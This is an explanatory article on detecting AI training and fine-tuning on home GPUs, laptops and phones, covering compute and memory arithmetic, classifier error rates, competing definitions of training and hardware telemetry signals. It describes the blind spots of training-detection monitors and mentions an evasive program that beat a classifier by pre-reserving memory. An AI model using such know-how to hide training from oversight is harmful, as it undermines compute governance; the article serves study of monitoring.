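# Detecting AI training and fine-tuning on consumer hardware

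## What training does on a personal computer, and what detecting it means

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, together with a procedure that multiplies and adds them to turn an input into an output. During training, a program measures the error in the model's output, computes how each parameter should change to reduce it, and updates the parameters. Inference runs the finished model to produce output without changing the parameters. Both consist mostly of matrix multiplication, and both run on the graphics cards (GPUs) that people buy for games. The question is whether an operating system, a graphics driver, a chip or an outside sensor could detect that a privately owned computer is training a model rather than running a game, rendering a film, simulating a physical system or answering a prompt.

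A desktop PC with an NVIDIA RTX 4060, a gaming card with 8 GB of memory, might run a game from eight to nine in the evening and fine-tune a language model from nine to ten. Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on a smaller set of data. An hour is a realistic time for this. In *Profiling LoRA/QLoRA Fine-Tuning Efficiency on Consumer GPUs*, Avinash (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an openly available model with 1.5 billion parameters, on the same type of card. Three passes over a few thousand instructions with answers took 3,494 seconds, or 58 minutes.

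The graphics card works hard in both hours, so knowing that it is busy does little to tell them apart. The order and timing of its operations could distinguish them.

### One training step

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training step starts with the forward pass. The program sends a batch of tokens through the model's layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of parameters, and then compares the model's predictions with the tokens that came next. The size of the mismatch is the loss. In the backward pass, the program goes through the layers in reverse order and computes gradients, which measure how the loss would change if each parameter changed slightly. Finally, the optimizer update combines the gradients with running averages from earlier steps and writes new parameter values, and the program moves on to the next batch. Avinash's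 58 minutes of training included 10,500 such steps, about three a second.

Inference consists only of forward passes. A chatbot runs the model over the prompt and then again for each token of the reply, without computing gradients or updating parameters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) make the same distinction between inference and training in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, and found that the optimizer update was the most recognizable part of training in the current that a data-centre GPU draws.

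The standard count of the arithmetic comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) and is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). In the forward pass, each parameter (or weight) is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass needs about 4N. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains that this is because the program must compute gradients for each layer's inputs as well as its parameters.

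A single layer shows where the factor of two comes from. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from an AI company, counts the work for one square matrix W:

- Forward: multiply the input x by W to get the output y.
- Backward, for the input: multiply the gradient of y by W transposed. This carries the error to the layer before.
- Backward, for the weights: multiply x by the gradient of y. This gives the change that W itself needs.

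Each line costs the same number of operations. Training therefore takes three matrix products where inference takes one, and over D tokens the total is

C ≈ 6ND.

For Avinash's run, with 1.5 billion parameters and 1.72 million tokens, the formula gives about 1.5 × 10^16 FLOP. This is an approximation because Kaplan and colleagues leave the embedding tables, which turn tokens into vectors, out of N and omit the part of the compute that grows with the length of the text. That part is small when the width of the model's layers is well above a twelfth of the text length in tokens. At the 512-token limit of Avinash's run, a twelfth is about 43, and real language models are many times wider than that.

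Per token, training takes three times as much arithmetic as inference, which Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, treat as a physical constraint that no training program can escape. But an observer outside the program does not see tokens. A card that runs inference for three hours does as much arithmetic as a card that trains for one hour, if both process tokens at the same rate, so total work or total energy alone cannot show whether a card was training.

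### Fine-tuning on cards, laptops and phones

Full fine-tuning updates every parameter, which takes more memory than most home machines have. The usual optimizers keep two values for each parameter they train, and the gradient adds a third. Even at two bytes per value, the weights and these extra values take up 12 GB for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which is too much for an 8 GB card, and the program also has to store intermediate results.

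Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, reduces the memory needed for training. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze the original matrix W, add to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and train only B and A. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With an inner dimension (the "rank") of 8, B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. B starts at zero, so the model at first behaves exactly like the original. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, LoRA cut the memory for training from 1.2 TB to 350 GB.

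The 4-bit variant, *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023), also shrinks the frozen weights. It stores them at 4 bits each, converts them back to 16 bits for each multiplication, and trains 16-bit adapters on top. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the frozen weights took 5,048 MB and the LoRA parameters 26 MB.

LoRA saves far more memory than arithmetic. The forward pass and the product that carries the error backwards still run through the whole frozen model. LoRA skips only the gradient of W, which leaves two of the three matrix products, or slightly more than two thirds of the FLOP of full fine-tuning by Thinking Machines' count. LoRA would then take about twice as much compute per token as inference, while full fine-tuning takes three times as much. On small machines, gradient checkpointing often cancels this saving. To fit in memory, the program discards most intermediate results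 of the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass, which adds roughly one more forward pass. Avinash used checkpointing, so 6ND is about right for that run, with recomputation taking the place of the gradient of W.

Phones can now fine-tune language models too. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, trained LoRA adapters for a 3-billion-parameter model, stored at 4 bits, on an iPhone 17 Pro. Three passes over one user's history of 405 product reviews took 1.74 hours and 47 percent of a battery charge. The phone overheated and slowed to about half its starting speed, mostly within minutes. Training on a history of 987 reviews drained a full battery before the run finished. Smaller models need fewer resources. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *MobileFineTuner*, ran both full fine-tuning and LoRA on real phones with models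 from the GPT-2, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

Desktop cards can train considerably larger models. Dettmers and colleagues reported in 2023 that their second-best model, with 33 billion parameters, could be trained in under 12 hours on a single consumer GPU. Laptops fall in between. By the same team's memory figures, a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would just fit on a 6 GB laptop card, leaving little memory for anything else.

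Geyko and colleagues also found that a software repair can change how long the parts of a training step take relative to each other. On their phone, the backward pass at first took 3.4 to 4.4 times as long as the forward pass, although the arithmetic predicted a factor of two. The cause was a faulty routine in Apple's MLX software that no code had ever called. After they repaired it, the ratio fell to between 1.8 and 2.2 with the same model, data and phone. A detector fitted to the earlier ratio would therefore have been looking for the wrong one after the repair.

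### Classifiers and their errors

A workload classifier is a program that assigns a running job to a class, such as training or rendering, from the traces the job leaves. These traces may come from an outside probe or from telemetry, the readings a device reports about itself, such as power draw, memory use and clock speed. Software reads telemetry from NVIDIA cards through NVML, the company's management library. Rahman and Tajdari sample nine NVML readings once a second and describe them as available on every NVIDIA GPU of the last several generations. However, Avinash could not get a power reading from the RTX 4060 because of driver limitations and had to assume 80 to 115 watts.

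Suppose that a classifier watches ten jobs on the PC from the opening example. The results here are invented.

| Job | Training? | Flagged as training? |
|---|---|---|
| Shooter game | no | no |
| Racing game | no | no |
| Video export | no | yes |
| 3D render | no | no |
| Chatbot session | no | yes |
| Image generator | no | no |
| LoRA on a chat model, one hour | yes | yes |
| LoRA on a chat model, three minutes | yes | no |
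| LoRA on an image generator | yes | yes |
| Small image classifier, from scratch | yes | yes |

The classifier flags three of the four training jobs, so its detection rate (also called recall) is 75 percent. It also flags two of the six other jobs, a false-positive rate of 33 percent. Three of its five flags are correct, so its precision is 60 percent.

Precision, unlike the detection and false-positive rates, depends on how common training is. Rahman and Tajdari report a detection rate of 98.90 percent, a false-positive rate of 3.06 percent and a precision of 97.39 percent on ordinary, undisguised work, but 867 of their 1,404 recorded runs were training. If training took up only 1 percent of the time on a home PC, then out of 1,000 equal stretches of time, the classifier would catch nearly all of the 10 that were training and wrongly flag about 30 of the other 990. About three in four flags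 would be wrong, even with the same error rates. Overall accuracy, which Rahman and Tajdari put at 98.2 percent, doesn't reveal this problem, because a program that never flagged anything would be 99 percent accurate on that PC.

Such a classifier outputs a probability of training, and whoever runs it can set the threshold for raising a flag. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed runs. It is unclear whether a 3 percent false-positive rate would hold in a home. Rahman and Tajdari included consumer hardware (an RTX 4050 laptop, an RTX 5080 desktop and rented RTX 5090s), and their non-AI work covered Blender rendering, video processing, scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining. They do not mention games, though the 14 runs they class as miscellaneous may include one. Their figures therefore do not clearly cover the evening in the opening example, when a game is followed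 by fine-tuning.

A detector also needs a definition of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, labels a five-second recording as training if it contains at least one complete optimizer step, and excludes recordings with only part of a step from the detection rate. That works on a fast data-centre GPU, but in one of Geyko and colleagues' tests a single step on the hot phone took 5.2 seconds, too long to fit in a five-second recording. A detector for phones would need a longer window or a different rule.

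### Three different detection tasks

Detecting AI on a computer can mean at least three things. The first is distinguishing AI work, such as running a language model, from other work, such as running a game or rendering. The second is distinguishing training from inference when a model is already known to be running. The third is distinguishing permitted training from forbidden training, which is usually what a rule-maker would care about.

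Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier first decides whether a recording shows AI work and, if it does, whether that work is training or inference. It sorted recordings into the three resulting classes with 97 percent accuracy, on models that were not in its training data. They recorded everything on one NVIDIA H200, a data-centre card, so the result doesn't give an accuracy figure for a gaming PC. It does show that the physical traces contain enough information to tell the classes apart. In the opening example, the first step alone would be enough to separate the PC's two hours, but not if the owner had spent the second hour chatting with a local model.

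Telling permitted from forbidden training is a different problem from detecting training. Rahman and Tajdari's readings give no access to the model's weights, the training data or the settings of the run. The researchers present this as an advantage because it protects the user's privacy, but it also means that the readings cannot show what the training is for. Fine-tuning a model on family letters takes the same steps as fine-tuning it on stolen ones. Geyko and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. Across five users' histories, the number of tokens predicted the duration of each run to within 6 percent, and the energy per token was the same in every run on battery power.

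Finer signals may reveal the content of a computation as well as its duration and energy use. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier attacks that used side channels to recover a model's structure and weights, and in some cases a user's text. An observer who had the data would still have to judge the purpose of the computation, which can't be determined from the machine alone.

A rule based on size alone is easier, because one can at least estimate size from the amount of computation. The US executive order in force from October 2023 to January 2025 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Avinash's hour on the RTX 4060 falls short of that threshold by a factor of more than six billion.

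Kimpson takes another approach, treating only declared work as permitted. The operator declares what the hardware will run, the inspector records what that work looks like, and a monitor flags anything that departs from the recordings. On one H200, with idle time and two kinds of inference as the declared work, the monitor gave few false alarms. When Kimpson left idle time out of the recordings, however, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the card was idle, because it could not distinguish harmless undeclared work from forbidden work. In a data centre that runs a short list of jobs, an inspector can fix this by completing the list. But the owner of a gaming PC has declared nothing and regularly installs new games.

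## Ordinary programs that also train models

One of those new games may itself train a model. The demo of *Half-Life 2 RTX*, a remake of a 2004 shooter with simulated light, contains small neural networks which, according to NVIDIA's *Half-Life 2 RTX Playable Demo Out Now*, train on the player's game data in real time. A detector that flagged this game would be technically right, and useless to someone looking for people who fine-tune language models. Anyone who builds a detector therefore has to decide which parameter updates should count as training. There are at least three candidate definitions:

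- The gradient definition counts any program that computes gradients and uses them to update parameters.
- The network definition counts such an update only if the parameters belong to a neural network.
- The size definition counts it only if the network is a general-purpose model, such as a language model, above some size.

With the size limit set, for example, at one billion parameters, frozen ones included, they sort common programs like this:

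| Program | Gradient | Network | Size | In consumer products now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA on a 1.5-billion-parameter chat model | yes | yes | yes | yes, as free software |
| Game with neural radiance caching | yes | yes | no | yes, in at least one demo |
| Gaussian splatting from photos | yes | no | no | yes, in scanning apps |
| Fitting a neural force field | yes | yes | no | no, research software |
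| Keyboard with federated learning | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Photo app that groups faces | no | no | no | yes |
| AI upscaling, frame generation, denoising | no | no | no | yes, in many games |
| Local chatbot | no | no | no | yes |

### A game that trains while it draws

Path tracing draws a scene by following simulated light as it bounces from surface to surface. Long paths take too much time, and a single path per pixel gives a noisy picture. *Real-time Neural Radiance Caching for Path Tracing* (Müller, Rousselle and colleagues, 2021) cuts the paths short and uses a neural network to estimate the light that the missing bounces would have added. Because lights and objects move during a game, the program trains the network during play rather than in advance. It follows a small share of the paths (typically under 3 percent) a little further and uses the light it finds there as training data.

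The network is tiny, with five hidden layers of 64 neurons and fewer than 25,000 parameters, but training it still involves a loss, a backward pass and an optimizer (Adam, which is also common for language models). The optimizer makes four updates per frame, or 864,000 in an hour of play at 60 frames a second. Avinash's LoRA run made 10,500 in about the same time. Every five-second recording of such a game would count as training under Kimpson's rule, which requires one complete optimizer step.

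On an RTX 3090, a high-end gaming card, training took an average of 1.11 milliseconds per frame, about 9 percent of the time needed to draw the frame. Inference took longer, at 1.59 milliseconds, because a full-HD frame needs about two million outputs from the network but only 65,536 training records. On the same amount of data, training is four to five times slower than inference. The card switches between rendering, inference and training within about 12 milliseconds.

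Gargiulo and Kulp found the optimizer update easy to recognize partly because it draws little current. They expect memory speed to limit the update, which leaves the arithmetic units with little to do. They recorded models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Fully fine-tuning even a 1.5-billion-parameter model involves processing about 12 GB of weights, gradients and running averages at every update. For the radiance cache, the same values take up about 0.2 MB, so its updates would probably be too brief to leave a comparable dip in the current. With telemetry at one reading per second, each reading would cover about 60 frames. Nobody seems to have tested how a workload classifier would label a game that trains a model while it renders. Rahman and Tajdari sort their runs into training, inference and other work, with no category for a program that renders and trains at once.

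Few released games use the technique so far. NVIDIA's version in *Half-Life 2 RTX* uses a grid of networks instead of the single network used by Müller and colleagues, and NVIDIA claims a speed-up of as much as 15 percent. When AMD, NVIDIA's main rival in gaming cards, launched its Redstone package of AI graphics features in late 2025, HotHardware said in *AMD FSR Redstone Tested* that it knew of no other release with radiance caching. AMD describes its own version as a model that trains continuously on the player's device. In July 2026 it was still a technical preview for developers. AMD showed it in a demo of *Warhammer 40,000: Darktide*, but Wccftech's *FSR Radiance Caching Requires Further Development and Optimization* reported that there was no current plan to release it in that game. HotHardware expects radiance caching to become common in the next generation of path-traced games. If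 it does, a large share of ordinary gaming would count as training under both the gradient and network definitions.

### Training without a neural network

The network definition also misses Gaussian splatting, which *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering* (2023) introduced. This technique turns a set of photographs into a scene that a viewer can move through. The scene consists of many soft, coloured blobs (the Gaussians). The program draws them from each camera's position, compares the result with the photograph and uses gradients to adjust the blobs' position, shape, opacity and colour. According to *RadSplat* (2024), it also splits, merges and removes blobs, so the number of parameters changes during the run.

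The 2023 paper uses the term "training times", and the training loop is the same as for a language model, but the model is a list of blobs rather than a neural network. In the usual form, each blob has 59 numbers, 48 of which describe how its colour changes with the viewing angle. A scene with three million blobs therefore has 177 million parameters, compared with 168 million in the language model that Kimpson trained on the H200.

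Niantic's Scaniverse app has fitted splats on the phone itself since 2024, and desktop programs fit them on gaming graphics cards. A family that scans its living room this way is training under the gradient definition but not under the network definition. The network definition is surely the better one for a rule about AI models, but it is hard to see how a power probe could be used to apply it, since fitting splats differs from training a network in what the fitted numbers represent.

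The gradient definition also covers more trivial cases. Microsoft Excel's Solver uses a gradient-based method by default, so a student who uses it to fit a curve to lab results would be training a model.

The problem is more serious in chemistry and materials science. To simulate a molecule, a program needs the force on every atom at every moment. Quantum-mechanical calculations give accurate forces but take very long, so researchers run a limited number of them and fit a faster model, called a machine-learned force field, to the results. Many of these models are neural networks, which open-source packages such as DeePMD-kit train with ordinary gradient steps and can train on a gaming card. Others are linear models whose parameters the program finds by solving a system of equations. The gradient and network definitions cover the neural networks but not the linear models, although both kinds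 serve the same purpose and use much of the same data. None of this is consumer software, but anyone can download it, and a graduate student's gaming PC is a likely place to find it.

A simulation that uses a trained force field usually runs a backward pass at every step, even though it never changes the network's parameters. The network predicts an energy, and the program uses the backward pass to compute the force on each atom from the slope of that energy as the atom moves. Language models don't run backward passes at inference. With a force field of this kind, only the optimizer update distinguishes training from use, so a detector that looked for backward passes would flag every simulation.

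### Phones that adapt to their owners

Phone keyboards use a model to suggest the next word, and the suggestions are better if the model has learned from what people type. Federated learning lets the keyboard's maker train on that text without collecting it. Each phone downloads the current model, trains a copy on its owner's recent typing and sends back only the changes to the parameters. A server averages the changes from many phones and distributes the improved model. Google has used federated learning in its Gboard keyboard since 2017. Phones train while they are idle, charging and on Wi-Fi.

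These phones are training by the gradient and network definitions. They train at the same hours and under the same conditions that suit a hobbyist's overnight fine-tuning run, so the time of day doesn't help distinguish the two. The model is small, though, and an early version had somewhat over a million parameters, about a thousandth the size of the one Avinash fine-tuned.

Federated learning also makes it harder to say which machine did the training. A phone may discard its trained copy after sending the changes, so the only lasting update happens on the server. Kimpson's recordings include a comparable case, in which fine-tuning runs count as training even though they discard every update and leave the model unchanged. This is the only workable choice for a power probe, because it detects the computation whether or not the program keeps the result. If training is defined as a lasting change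 to the model, the probe cannot observe whether it happened.

Photo apps often learn to recognize a relative without any training in this sense. A fixed network turns each face into a list of numbers, and the app groups similar lists. When the owner types in a name, the app stores it as a label without changing the network. None of the three definitions covers this, although the app has adapted to its owner in a way most people would call learning.

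### AI work that trains nothing

Programs that run neural networks without training them are far more common on gaming PCs. Chip.pl's *Minecraft Java z path tracingiem* (2026) lists what DLSS, NVIDIA's set of AI graphics functions, does in current games. Super Resolution builds a sharp image from one the card drew at lower resolution, Ray Reconstruction improves ray-traced lighting, and frame generation inserts extra frames between those the game has drawn. In normal play, the networks behind these functions are already trained and only run forward passes. So are the networks in the AI denoisers that renderers such as Blender offer for cleaning up grainy images.

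These functions are now common. NVIDIA (2025) counted more than 175 games and programs with DLSS 4 in August 2025. In Gamereactor's *Introducing AMD FSR 'Redstone'*, a transcript of a launch video, AMD expected more than 200 games to support its AI upscaler by the end of 2025. It named *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* as the first game with its AI denoiser. Blake-Davies (2026), in *AMD FSR SDK 2.4 Brings ML Upscaling to RX 6000 Series*, announced that the upscaler would also run on an older series of Radeon cards and some Ryzen processors.

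A detector that treated heavy use of AI hardware as a sign of training would flag many games. NVIDIA's gaming cards have Tensor Cores, circuits built for matrix multiplication, and a 2025 preview of Microsoft's DirectX gave game developers direct access to them from shaders, the small programs that compute the colour of each pixel. In its announcement of the preview, NVIDIA also offers tools to train and run small networks inside shaders, so a program that contains graphics code may still be training a model.

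Local chatbots are an even closer match, because they run the same kind of model that people fine-tune. NVIDIA now also supplies game developers with Qwen 3.5 4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, so that characters can answer the player on the player's own machine. That model is more than twice the size of the one in Avinash's fine-tuning run. A game could hold a large general-purpose model in memory for hours without training anything, so the size definition must also require an update to the model.

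### What size, duration and type can separate

The presence of gradients is a poor test because it doesn't distinguish a model with 25,000 parameters from one with several billion. Duration is a better one. Steps in Avinash's run took a third of a second each and ran back to back for an hour, while the radiance cache trains for about a millisecond before the card returns to drawing. A rule requiring several minutes of uninterrupted training would exclude the game but not splatting, which can also keep a card busy with nothing else for minutes at a time. The rule would also miss short LoRA runs.

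If size is measured by the number of parameters a program changes, fine-tuning a capable chatbot can wrongly rank well below a hobbyist's splatted scene. The adapters that Dettmers and colleagues trained on a 7-billion-parameter model took up 26 MB, or about 13 million parameters, far fewer than the 177 million in the splatted scene.

Counting arithmetic operations has a different flaw. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, with training records in place of tokens, an hour of radiance caching at 60 frames a second takes about 2 × 10^15 FLOP. Avinash's hour-long LoRA run took 1.5 × 10^16, only seven or eight times as much. Any limit high enough to allow an hour of play would also allow about eight minutes of LoRA training on Avinash's card, and a limit that allowed a full day of play would allow Avinash's whole run. In general, a size limit high enough to ignore games and keyboards on home machines also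 misses the small fine-tuning runs that are the main reason to check those machines.

Ranking models by total parameters, including frozen ones, gives the most sensible order. The radiance cache has fewer than 25,000, the keyboard about a million, the splatted scene 177 million, and the LoRA run 1.5 billion. But a limit of one billion would miss fine-tuning of smaller language models, including Kimpson's, and a lower limit would also catch the larger splatted scenes. Checking the type of model would rule those scenes out, since anyone who can inspect one can tell that a list of blobs is not a language model.

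A detector usually can't inspect the model itself. Memory use is a weak guide to the model's size, because 1.5 billion parameters take 3 GB at 16 bits each and under 1 GB at 4 bits, and a game can fill the same space with textures. You can't tell from the arithmetic whether a model is general-purpose, because a network trained on protein sequences can perform the same matrix products as one trained on text. Software that can read the model's files might distinguish the two, if the owner has not renamed or encrypted the files.

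Total compute can at least be measured in principle, but not from a single reading. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) considers how a developer could prove that it has not trained a model above some FLOP limit. The developer would have to account for every workload in its data centres and show that they add up to the full capacity of the chips, since any unexplained capacity could have been used for part of a training run. For a home PC, the same proof would have to cover every game, video export and idle night. Accounting for a run spread over several machines, as in federated learning, would require records from all of them.

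*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for rules as fine-tuning grows more powerful and the two kinds of work become more alike. A game with a radiance cache already does both training and inference in every frame.

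## How training differs from games, rendering, simulation and inference

A detector that cannot read a program's files has to rely on how the program uses the hardware. Training fills memory with values that a finished model doesn't need, and chips that share a training run have to exchange gradients. The arithmetic runs mostly on circuits built for multiplying matrices, which are mostly idle during a short phase at the end of each step. These traces are easier to detect in a data centre than on a home PC, where several of them are weaker or absent.

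### Memory

Most developers train large models in mixed precision, usually with the Adam optimizer. The program multiplies matrices with 16-bit numbers, which is fast, but keeps a second copy of every parameter at 32 bits and applies the updates to that copy. *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) explains that the copy is necessary because an update is often so small next to the parameter that rounding to 16 bits erases it. On a Mandarin speech model, applying the updates directly to 16-bit parameters led to a relative accuracy loss of 80 percent.

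For each parameter, the program therefore stores:

- 2 bytes for the 16-bit parameter
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for the 32-bit copy
- 4 bytes for Adam's running average of the gradient
- 4 bytes for Adam's running average of the squared gradient

That makes 16 bytes per parameter, the figure given in *ZeRO* (2019), a paper on fitting very large models into memory, and in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026). Training a model with 8 billion parameters therefore takes 128 GB, eight times the 16 GB it needs just to run at 16 bits. Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. *ZeRO* reports that a GPU with 32 GB could not train the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 with the usual software, although the model's weights take up only 3 GB.

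NVIDIA's RTX 5090 gaming card also has 32 GB. At 16 bytes per parameter, it could train at most 2 billion parameters, and that would leave no room for activations. An RTX 4060 with 8 GB could train at most half a billion on the same basis.

LoRA needs much less memory than full fine-tuning because it freezes the model's parameters and trains only a small adapter. At 4 bits each, 8 billion frozen parameters take up 4 GB and need no gradients, 32-bit copies or running averages. Only the adapter needs 16 bytes per parameter, which comes to 0.64 GB for an adapter with 40 million parameters.

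| Use of an 8-billion-parameter model | Weights | Gradients, 32-bit copy and averages | Total before activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training in mixed precision | 16 GB | 112 GB | 128 GB |
| LoRA on 4-bit weights | 4.08 GB | 0.56 GB | 4.64 GB |
| Inference at 16 bits | 16 GB | none | 16 GB |
| Inference at 4 bits | 4 GB | none | 4 GB |

Real programs need somewhat more memory than the number of bits per parameter implies. Dettmers and colleagues reported 5,048 MB for the frozen weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, while 4 bits per parameter would give 3.5 GB. But a chatbot that runs the same 4-bit model has to hold the same weights, so the extra memory doesn't help distinguish fine-tuning from inference.

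The chatbot also stores intermediate results for the conversation so far, while LoRA training stores activations for the backward pass. Both grow with the length of the text, and either program could easily use five or six gigabytes. NVML reports how much memory is in use but not what it contains. A chatbot running at 16 bits uses more than three times as much memory as the LoRA run, so a rule based on high memory use would flag the chatbot and miss the training.

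Even full training doesn't always need 16 bytes per parameter. *M+Adam* (2026) counts 8 to 10 bytes, gradients included, for versions of Adam that store the running averages at 16 bits. *FP8-LM* (2023) reached 6 bytes by storing some of the values at 8 bits. *BAdam* (2024) instead updates one block of the model at a time, so that the gradients, 32-bit copy and averages exist only for that block. For M billion parameters in D equal blocks, it needs

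2M + 16M/D gigabytes.

A model with 8 billion parameters in 32 blocks needs 16 + 4 = 20 GB. The program fits on an RTX 5090 and leaves 12 GB for activations, even though every parameter can change during the run.

How memory use changes over time is somewhat more informative. A training program typically allocates its memory during the first few steps and then reuses it, so memory use climbs and levels off. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier takes as inputs the change in memory use during the first 30 seconds and the time until it levels off. They added these features after one of their evasive programs got past an earlier version by reserving memory before it was needed. A game's memory use probably follows a different pattern, because the game loads and drops textures as the player moves around. But a renderer or a chatbot may also load its data once, after which its memory use stays level.

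### Traffic between chips

In a data centre, chips that train a model together also have to exchange gradients. The simplest way to split a training run across chips is data parallelism, in which every chip holds a full copy of the model and computes gradients for a different part of the batch. Before the optimizer update, the chips combine their gradients in an operation called an all-reduce, so that every copy of the model changes in the same way.

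In a ring all-reduce with N chips, each chip cuts its gradients into N pieces. The chips pass these pieces around the ring and add their own values along the way. After N − 1 transfers, each chip holds the finished sum for one piece, and another N − 1 transfers bring every finished piece to every chip. If the gradients have a total size of S, each chip sends

2 × (N − 1)/N × S

and receives the same amount. The 16-bit gradients of a 70-billion-parameter model take up 140 GB. With 8 chips, each one sends 245 GB per step, and with a thousand chips it sends almost exactly 280 GB. With a single card, N − 1 is zero and the card sends no gradients at all.

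The 280 GB figure is a simplification because it assumes that each chip trains a full copy of the model, which would take 1,120 GB of memory per chip. The largest chip in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, the B200, has 192 GB, so real runs of this size also divide the model's values among the chips. In fully sharded training, each chip stores only its own share. It collects the missing parameters for the forward pass and again for the backward pass, then sends the other chips the gradients for their shares. This traffic can reach 420 GB per chip per step under the communication model in *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*. Chips that run inference together exchange activations but no gradients.

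Rahman and Tajdari report that their classifier recognized the traffic of fully sharded training on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. None of their nine NVML readings measures NVLink, the direct connection between NVIDIA's data-centre chips, so the classifier presumably relied on the traffic's side effects on those readings.

One such side effect is a drop in power while the chips wait for each other. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated power traces for a data centre where this happens about once a second. In their model, computing takes up 55 to 80 percent of each step, and power falls by roughly 30 percent for the rest of it. They took these values from published descriptions of data centres. They also measured a single A100, an older data-centre card. It drew about 370 watts, and the rhythm of the steps changed that by only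 a few watts, or 0.4 percent. They consider a single card the weakest case, because it has no communication phase.

Most home PCs have one graphics card, so this weakest case is the normal one. The card still exchanges data with the rest of the computer over PCIe, and NVML reports that traffic. But a 512-token training text is only a few kilobytes. A game that streams textures during play would send far more, so heavy traffic is, if anything, a sign of a game.

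A PC that trains on two cards must exchange gradients between them. For the 40-million-parameter adapter, the formula gives 80 MB per card at each step, a small load for a connection that carries several gigabytes a second. Traffic is much heavier if a program keeps Adam's values in the computer's main memory because they don't fit on the card. Full fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model would then send 3 GB of gradients to the processor and return 3 GB of new parameters at every step. Regular transfers of that size in both directions would be unusual for a game, but nobody seems to have tested them as a way to detect training at home.

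### Number formats and matrix units

Different kinds of work also need different precision. A 64-bit number holds about 16 significant decimal digits, a 32-bit number about 7, a 16-bit number about 3 and an 8-bit number barely more than 1. Scientific programs often use 64 bits because rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. Games mostly use 32 bits. Neural networks can work with much less precise numbers, which take up less memory and are faster to process.

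These calculations run on different circuits as well. The ordinary cores of a graphics card do single multiplications and additions in thousands of parallel threads, which suits pixels and particles. Matrix units, such as NVIDIA's Tensor Cores, multiply whole blocks of numbers in one instruction. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) cites workload analyses in which matrix multiplication makes up more than 90 percent of a language model's floating-point operations. Matrix units do these multiplications in 16-bit or 8-bit formats, and the ordinary cores contribute little.

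A detector with access to the right counters could use this difference. The Kempner Institute's *Workload Classification & Health States*, the documentation for a GPU monitoring program, lists simple rules based on NVIDIA's guidance:

- If matrix units are active at least 50 percent of the time and the chip's processors at least 60 percent, the program reports "tensor-heavy compute".
- If 64-bit circuits are active at least 20 percent of the time and the processors at least 50 percent, it reports scientific computing.
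- If memory is active at least 50 percent of the time and the processors less than 50 percent, it reports memory-bound work.

The rules run in a fixed order, and the first match decides the label. They are thresholds for a dashboard, not results from tests on known programs, and they rely on counters from NVIDIA's data-centre monitoring tools. They put training and large-scale inference in the same class because both keep the matrix units busy.

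On a gaming PC, even the line between AI and other work is less clear. NVIDIA gives its gaming cards few 64-bit circuits, so people who run simulations at home have good reason to use 32-bit arithmetic, as games do. Games also use the matrix units for AI upscaling.

The number format isn't enough to tell whether a model is being trained or only run. A chatbot may calculate at 16 or 8 bits, and *FP8-LM* uses 8-bit numbers in training too. QLoRA fine-tuning multiplies at 16 bits, as do some local chatbots that store their weights at 4 bits. Mixed-precision training also does some 32-bit arithmetic on the ordinary cores, but only briefly, during the optimizer update.

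Matrix multiplication doesn't even prove that a neural network is involved. Gargiulo and Kulp included bare 16-bit and 8-bit matrix multiplications among their 25 non-AI workloads. *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks and other anomalies, used sustained matrix multiplication as its example of legitimate training. A classifier built on one experiment's labels would therefore mislabel matrix multiplication in the other.

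### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline model

Arithmetic intensity captures more of the difference between programs than the choice of circuit. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a paper on simulating language-model inference, defines it as

arithmetic intensity = floating-point operations / bytes of data moved.

A square weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, stored at 16 bits, takes up about 34 MB. A chatbot that serves one person generates its reply one token at a time, and for each token it has to read all 34 MB to carry out about 34 million operations, an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte. In training, the program can multiply 512 tokens by the same matrix at once, so it reads the matrix once and does 512 times as much arithmetic. Even with the inputs and outputs counted, the intensity is about 410 FLOP per byte.

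The roofline model uses this number to calculate how fast an operation can run. At low intensity, the arithmetic units wait for data, so the maximum speed rises in proportion to intensity. At high intensity, data arrive fast enough that the chip's peak arithmetic speed becomes the limit. On a chart, these limits form a sloping line and a flat line, like a roof, that meet at the ridge point. Operations below the ridge point are memory-bound, and those above it are compute-bound.

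*MLSYSIM* (2026), which describes a modelling tool for AI hardware, puts the ridge point of NVIDIA's H100 data-centre chip at about 148 FLOP per byte, assuming the chip reaches half its peak speed. In the tool's estimates, image recognition with the ResNet-50 network is memory-bound when processing one image at a time but compute-bound with eight, and it reaches 771 FLOP per byte with 256. A 7-billion-parameter language model generating replies stays near 10 FLOP per byte, however many it generates at once.

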